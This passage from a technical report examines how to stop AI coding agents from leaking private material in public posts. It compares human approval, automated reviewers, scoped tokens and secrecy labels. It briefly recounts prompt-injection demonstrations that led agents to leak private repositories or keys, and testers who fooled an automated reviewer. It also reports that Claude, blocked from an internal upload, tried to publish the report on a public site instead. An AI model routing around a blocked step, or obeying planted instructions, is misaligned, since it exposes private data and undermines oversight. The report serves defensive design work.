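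People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they were still overseeing the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step. That is a reasonable way to supervise edits on one's own computer, which are usually easy to reverse. It doesn't work for leaks, because a user who interrupts the agent after it posts a comment is too late to prevent the leak, as a merge reviewer would be.

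*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had contained too little information for the user to decide. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything, so carelessness only partly explains these failures. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the check when they were short of time.

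### How carefully people review agents' pull requests

People have more reason to read a pull request carefully than an approval prompt, which they can answer in seconds. If reviewers stayed alert when reading pull requests, a project could hope for the same care when people approve posts, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones. Between the first and last tenths of a reviewer's experience, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

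Better agents could explain the higher approval rate, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to rule this out. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which looks more like habit than justified trust. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also reports that reviewers approve more as they gain experience, but it seems to draw on the same data and gives identical coefficients, so it is not independent confirmation.

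*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The share of agents' merged pull requests in its sample that had received no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for pull requests by people. Both findings can be true, since projects may have started to review more of the agents' work while each experienced reviewer looked less closely.

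Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for pull requests by people was 21.5%. Requiring approval before posting will often not add an independent reviewer either, because the person asked to approve is usually the one who assigned the task and wants it finished.

None of these studies measured how long people spent reading. Yu and colleagues measured how long pull requests waited between being opened and being reviewed. The median rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but they think most of the increase was time in a queue. Comment counts are also a poor guide to effort. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five agents received more comments than those from people, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found less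 discussion. Automated reviewers may explain part of this disagreement. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents wrote 72% of the review comments on other agents' work.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. The best figures for how long a single approval decision takes are still the 16 to 39 seconds that Hossain and colleagues recorded.

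### What approval costs and what still gets through

Suppose agents on a busy public project draft 200 comments a day, and a maintainer spends 30 seconds reviewing each before it is posted. Approval then takes 100 minutes a day, or about 608 hours a year, which is roughly a third of a full-time job.

Suppose also that one comment in 10,000 contains a leak. Nobody has measured this rate, so it serves only as an illustration. If *c* is the share of leaks that the maintainer catches, the number that still get through each year is

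365 × 200 × (1 / 10,000) × (1 − *c*) = 7.3 × (1 − *c*).

A maintainer who catches 80% of leaks lets about 1.5 a year through. The table shows other catch rates, some of them taken from the experiments.

| Share of leaks caught | Basis for the figure | Leaks that get through per year | Hours of work per leak prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Assumption | 0.07 | 84 |
| 95% | Assumption | 0.4 | 88 |
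| 80% | Assumption | 1.5 | 104 |
| 76% | Best prompt tested by Hossain and colleagues | 1.8 | 110 |
| 45% | Shortest prompt tested by Hossain and colleagues | 4.0 | 185 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | 6.3 | 613 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 6.9 | 1,667 |

The 80% assumption is probably generous. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were forbidden, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. The maintainer in this example would see one leak every 50 days on average, with 9,999 harmless comments for each. That is closer to Anthropic's test, where most of the prompts were routine and people did much worse.

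Thirty seconds is also only enough to read about 120 words at an ordinary speed, which leaves no time to consider where a name came from. The volunteers needed 39 seconds when they had a log to read, and at that rate 200 comments would take more than two hours a day.

Requiring approval would also block some harmless comments. With the best prompt, the volunteers refused 14% of harmless requests, which would be about 28 comments a day in this project. A real maintainer who rarely saw a leak would presumably refuse far fewer, but would probably also catch fewer leaks.

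Whether approval is worth the time depends mainly on how often the agents leak. If one comment in a million contained a leak, the project would expect about one leak every 14 years without approval, and spending 608 hours a year on it would be a poor use of time. If the agents handle medical records, preventing a single leak might justify those hours. But at the original leak rate, a maintainer who wanted fewer than one leak in ten years would still have to catch 98.6% of them, a far higher share than people caught in either experiment.

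### Asking less often

A project can reduce the burden of approval by requiring it only for posts that could contain something private. The simplest rule is based on the destination. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether a push or pull request is going to a public, private or trusted place, because the same code can be routine in one repository and a leak in another. A human approval step could use the same distinction and not require approval for work in the team's own private repositories.

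A narrower rule would require approval only when the agent has read private material before writing in public. If that applied to one in ten of the project's comments, the maintainer would have 20 to check each day, which would take 10 minutes at the original pace. If every leak is among those 20, the others can be posted automatically without leaking anything. The maintainer could instead keep spending 100 minutes a day and give each comment five minutes, enough time to open the private source and compare it with the comment.

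This rule would have paused the comment in the GitLost demonstration, because the agent had just read a private repository. It would also work for accidental leaks, since it doesn't depend on anybody recognizing an attack. But it needs a broad definition of private material. If it covered only private repositories, it would miss the customer complaint in the support system. It would also have to cover the user's own instructions, earlier conversations and any credentials that the agent can reach. If a team has its agent read the internal chat at the start of every session, every post will need approval, and the rule won't reduce the number of approvals.

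The rule also depends on a reliable record of what the agent has read. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where an agent's files come from and tested it on 120 forbidden actions. It flagged 107, missed 7 and was inconclusive on 6. If a monitor for public comments did as well and sent every flagged or inconclusive case to a maintainer who catches 80% of leaks, about 1.8 leaks a year would get through, compared with 1.5 if the maintainer reviewed every comment, but the maintainer would spend much less time on review. When the record of the agent's actions was incomplete, however, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected only 64% of violations that depend on earlier steps, down from 86%.

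Some people already apply a narrower rule by hand. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai, who lets Claude Code do all of his coding without approving individual actions. When it reviews other people's pull requests on his behalf, he switches back to approval prompts and reads each review before it is posted. This takes him little effort because he approves only the text that other people will read.

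Using an automated reviewer is another way to ask users for approval less often. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by risk as the only approach that promised both high security and few interruptions, and said that no commercial product had adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer something close to it. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's use of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7, and only 3 of those refusals led to a question to the user.

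In Anthropic's own experiment, its classifier did far better than the testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). At that rate, the worked example would have about 0.8 leaks a year, and review would take almost no human effort. The classifier has also stopped at least one probable leak at Anthropic, when Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

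Adding a person behind the classifier would have helped very little in that experiment. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases, with the sources attached, might do considerably better than someone working through a stream of routine prompts, but nobody seems to have tested this for public comments.

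An automated reviewer can also be fooled. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's version into approving commands it should have stopped, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. It caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which agents overstepped their task, including unintended transfers of data. A project with little confidential data could reasonably accept that rate and let its agents post without human approval. A project that gives its agents customer records would do better to run the automated check on every public write and have a person approve each post an agent makes after reading those records.

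## Limiting what a publicly posting agent can read

An agent that can read nothing private has little to leak, so a project can let it post in public without checking each comment first. Unlike approval before posting, limiting access adds no daily work for the maintainers and doesn't depend on how alert they are. But the agent can't do tasks that need private material, such as using private code to answer a public bug report.

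### Tokens for one repository

The access token sets the most basic limit on what an agent can read. GitHub gives each workflow run a short-lived token that covers only the workflow's own repository, as OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* explains. With that token, an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows can read its own repository and all public ones. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* says that reading other private repositories also requires a personal access token or a GitHub App, which is an integration with its own permissions. The owner can restrict a personal token to chosen repositories and to certain content, such as issues but not code.

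Somebody has to add the wider access deliberately, but it may not be obvious afterwards. GitHub Agentic Workflows use a token stored under a reserved name even when the workflow file doesn't mention it. A maintainer who reads only that file could therefore underestimate what the agent can read.

Workflow authors can also limit what the agent can read without changing the token. One setting restricts the agent's GitHub tools to the current repository, to public repositories or to a list of repositories.

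By default, the agent doesn't have the tools for reading security alerts, which can be private even in a public repository, but authors can add those tools.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A narrow token doesn't help much if the agent can find other credentials on the machine where it runs. In an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow, keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that every program on the machine can read. GitHub therefore runs the agent of an Agentic Workflow in an isolated container and stores the keys outside it. The agent reaches its language model through a proxy that holds the model's key, and other tools through a gateway that holds theirs, so it can use these services without seeing the keys.

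This arrangement should prevent thefts like that of the Gemini key in *GitInject*. *GitInject* also provides the best experimental evidence for limiting what an agent can reach. In its experiments, keeping the access token out of the project's files stopped most of the leaks without making the agent less useful.

GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between limiting what a coding agent can read and giving it the compilers, scripts and other files it needs from the machine. GitHub lets the agent see the machine's files but covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent could presumably still read a key in a folder that nobody thought to cover.

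According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agent can't read repository secrets by default, though some of its tools may use them. The agent can therefore still receive data that those secrets protect. For example, a tool could log in to a customer database and return customers' records to the agent without showing it the password.

### One repository per session

Invariant's rule lets the user's token stay broad but limits the agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model compares the agent's tool calls and blocks any call that names a different repository or owner from an earlier one. In Invariant's demonstration, the agent had already read an issue in the public Pac-Man repository, so the rule would have blocked its first attempt to open a private one. The user could still work on the private repository in a new session. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner prefer this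 to relying on tokens alone, which they find too rigid.

The rule unnecessarily stops an agent from comparing two public repositories. It also misses some leaks. The agent in the timeline took the customer's name from a support system and published it in the only repository it used, so the rule would not have stopped it. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could also carry material from a private repository into a public one. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner report no test of how many attacks the rule stops or how many ordinary tasks it prevents.

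### Labels for secrecy and trust

A more flexible method tracks where information came from and restricts where it can go. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a version that GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, designed for Agentic Workflows. Every agent and every piece of data has a secrecy label, which lists the private sources involved, and an integrity label, which records how much the project trusts the content.

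If *S* stands for a secrecy label and ⊆ means "is contained in", the secrecy rules are:

- the agent may read a source only if *S*(source) ⊆ *S*(agent);
- the agent may write to a destination only if *S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(destination).

Suppose a company keeps customer complaints in a private repository and the date converter in a public one. The private repository's label is {complaints}, and the public repository's label is empty. The rules give these results, if the integrity rules raise no objection:

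| Agent's secrecy label | Read complaints | Write to the complaints repository | Post on the date converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | Yes | Yes |
| {complaints} | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that has read the complaints must have the label {complaints}. The date converter's empty label doesn't include complaints, so the system refuses the post. Unlike a scanner that looks for passwords, the system doesn't need to recognize the customer's name as private, and it works the same way whether the agent is under attack or has made a mistake.

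In GitHub Next's design, the agent needs the {complaints} label before it can read anything there, so it can't post publicly even if it never opens a complaint. FIDES, a research system that GitHub Next cites as similar, is less restrictive. As *SPA* (2026) describes it, FIDES combines the labels of everything the agent has seen so far and checks each tool call against the result. An agent under FIDES could answer ten public issues and would lose the ability to post only after it opened a complaint.

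The integrity label is meant to keep out planted instructions. Merged code has the highest level, followed by content from the project's owners, members and collaborators ("approved"), outside contributors ("unapproved"), and people with no connection to the project ("none"). The workflow's author sets a minimum level, and the gateway removes anything below it before the agent sees it.

This filter does not prevent accidental leaks, and it can keep a triage agent from seeing issues filed by the people it is supposed to help. If someone who has never contributed to the date converter reports the leap-year fault, an agent with the minimum set to "approved" or even "unapproved" won't see the report. A maintainer can let an individual issue through by adding a label, which is another form of approval before the run. GitHub suggests "unapproved" for community triage, and "none" only where people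 always review the agent's output before applying it.

### What GitHub enforces

Since a release on 17 March 2026, Agentic Workflows in public repositories have automatically applied integrity filtering with an "approved" minimum, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). The public preview that GitHub (2026) announced in June also included the filter.

The status of the secrecy rules is less clear. According to GitHub Next's undated description, the system tracks secrecy but doesn't yet block anything because of it, so it can't prevent leaks between repositories. That description seems out of date, because GitHub's *feat* (2026) lets authors opt out of default protections against private material reaching public places. This code change was merged on 12 July, less than a week after Noma published GitLost.

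The more important default limits what the agent can read. According to the documentation for GitHub's *MCP Gateway*, the component that handles the agent's tool calls, an agent whose workflow belongs to a public repository can read only public repositories. With this default on, the GitLost agent could not have read the private README through the gateway, however broad its token was. The other default appears to check whether a destination is public before the gateway accepts a write. This check matters most when a workflow runs in a private repository and posts to a public one, because the reading limit doesn't cover that case.

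The check on destinations replaces a rule that did little to prevent leaks. GitHub previously had the gateway accept every write from any agent that could read all repositories, so the check was weakest for the agents with the widest access.

Some of GitHub's other pages are out of date. One still gives "all" as the default reading scope, and a published version of GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* covers only integrity. GitHub is also still extending the system. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) reports that a September release automatically generates information-flow policies for workflows that use a GitHub App. A team that depends on these protections should test them on its own version, for example by putting a harmless phrase in a private repository and asking the public agent to quote it.

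GitHub Next reports no evaluation of its labels, so its account doesn't show how many leaks they would prevent or how many useful posts they would block. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) says that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, which an attacker can confuse, but *SPA* describes FIDES as checking every tool call. GitHub Next's design avoids relying on the model for enforcement by having ordinary software compare the labels, though the software's decisions can only be as accurate as those labels.

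### Private material from other sources

Each of these limits covers some ways for private material to reach a public post and misses others:

| Source of private material | One-repository token | Credentials kept away | One repository per session | Secrecy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another private repository | Stops it | No effect | Stops it | Stop it, if enforced |
| A key on the agent's machine | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
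| The user's prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect | Only if somebody labels the prompt |
| Notes from an earlier session | No effect | No effect | No effect | Only if the notes keep their labels |
| Slack, Jira or a customer database | No effect | No effect | No effect | Only if that service's data has labels |
| A security alert in the same public repository | Only if the token can't read alerts | No effect | No effect | Only if alerts have their own label |

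The prompt is the hardest source to control, because the user supplies the private material directly. If a maintainer writes "fix the fault that Ana Ruiz complained about", the prompt gives the agent a customer's name before it reads any files. GitHub's connector for language models can catch some private material at the last moment. Since August 2025, it has scanned tool calls involving public repositories, but only for credentials (GitHub, 2025).

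An agent's memory can undo a limit that worked in an earlier session. For example, GitHub's clean-up agent jsweep records which files it has handled and keeps that record between runs. The record is harmless, but an agent that took notes on customer complaints would need to store the secrecy label with the notes.

Somebody has to write the labelling rules for connected services. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* explains that the method needs labels for all the data an agent takes in and a policy for each tool. GitHub Next plans to cover Jira, Slack and internal databases, each with its own labelling component. Until those components exist, a team that connects its support system to a public agent can't rely on labels to keep complaints private.

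An attacker might also get information out through indirect channels, such as the timing of an agent's posts. GitHub excludes these channels from its threat model. That is reasonable for most projects because the channels carry little data, but they could still leak a short password.

### Harmless posts after a private read

Labels can also block posts that contain nothing private. Suppose a FIDES-style agent reads one complaint and then wants to ask a user, "Which version are you running?" The question reveals nothing, but the system refuses to post it. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet trace which inputs influenced a particular sentence from a language model, so the system has to assume that every output carries the labels of all the inputs. An agent collects more labels the longer it works, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security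 and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the combined label "can quickly become too restrictive".

One remedy is to split the work between two models, so that the model that plans actions never sees the material that would restrict it. CaMeL and FIDES do this for untrusted text. It might also help with secrets if the second model returned only a short answer, such as whether a fault was in the private code, but somebody would still have to decide whether the answer was safe to publish.

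*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much private information each output contains. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* proposes having a separate language model compare the agent's proposed output with the protected records and answer only "safe" or "blocked". Either method could let the question about the version through. But both lose part of the appeal of labels, because they replace a fixed rule with a judgement that may be wrong.

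### Answering a public bug report from private code

Some useful tasks require an agent to read private material and write in public. Suppose a company's website runs on private code and uses the public date converter. A user reports in the public repository that the website rejects 29 February as a date of birth. An agent confined to public material can ask for details, but it can't find a fault in the website's code. It may even blame the date converter and start changing code that works correctly.

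Such tasks are common enough that GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* describes several ways to coordinate agents across repositories. The company could use two agents. The first reads the private code and writes its diagnosis in a private issue, but can't post publicly. A maintainer reads the diagnosis and writes one sentence for the user: "The fault is on our website, and we expect to fix it this week." The second agent, which has no private access, posts that sentence and handles the rest of the conversation.

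The maintainer's step is essential because, if the first agent passed its diagnosis directly to the second, the second could publish private code without ever having had access to the repository. Security researchers use the term "declassification" for controlled releases like the maintainer's. The maintainer is still approving material before it is posted, but only for reports that need private code, and knows each time that private material is involved.

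An author who wants a single agent to do the whole job can use the opt-out that GitHub added in July. The blanket version removes both the reading limit and the check on destinations, and GitHub rejects it in strict mode, which is the default. A narrower version exempts only named tools from the check on destinations. With either version, the agent may again post what it has read from private sources, so a person should approve each of its public posts. A person should also approve each public post by an agent that receives customer names in its prompts or can search the company's internal chat, even if its token covers only one public repository.
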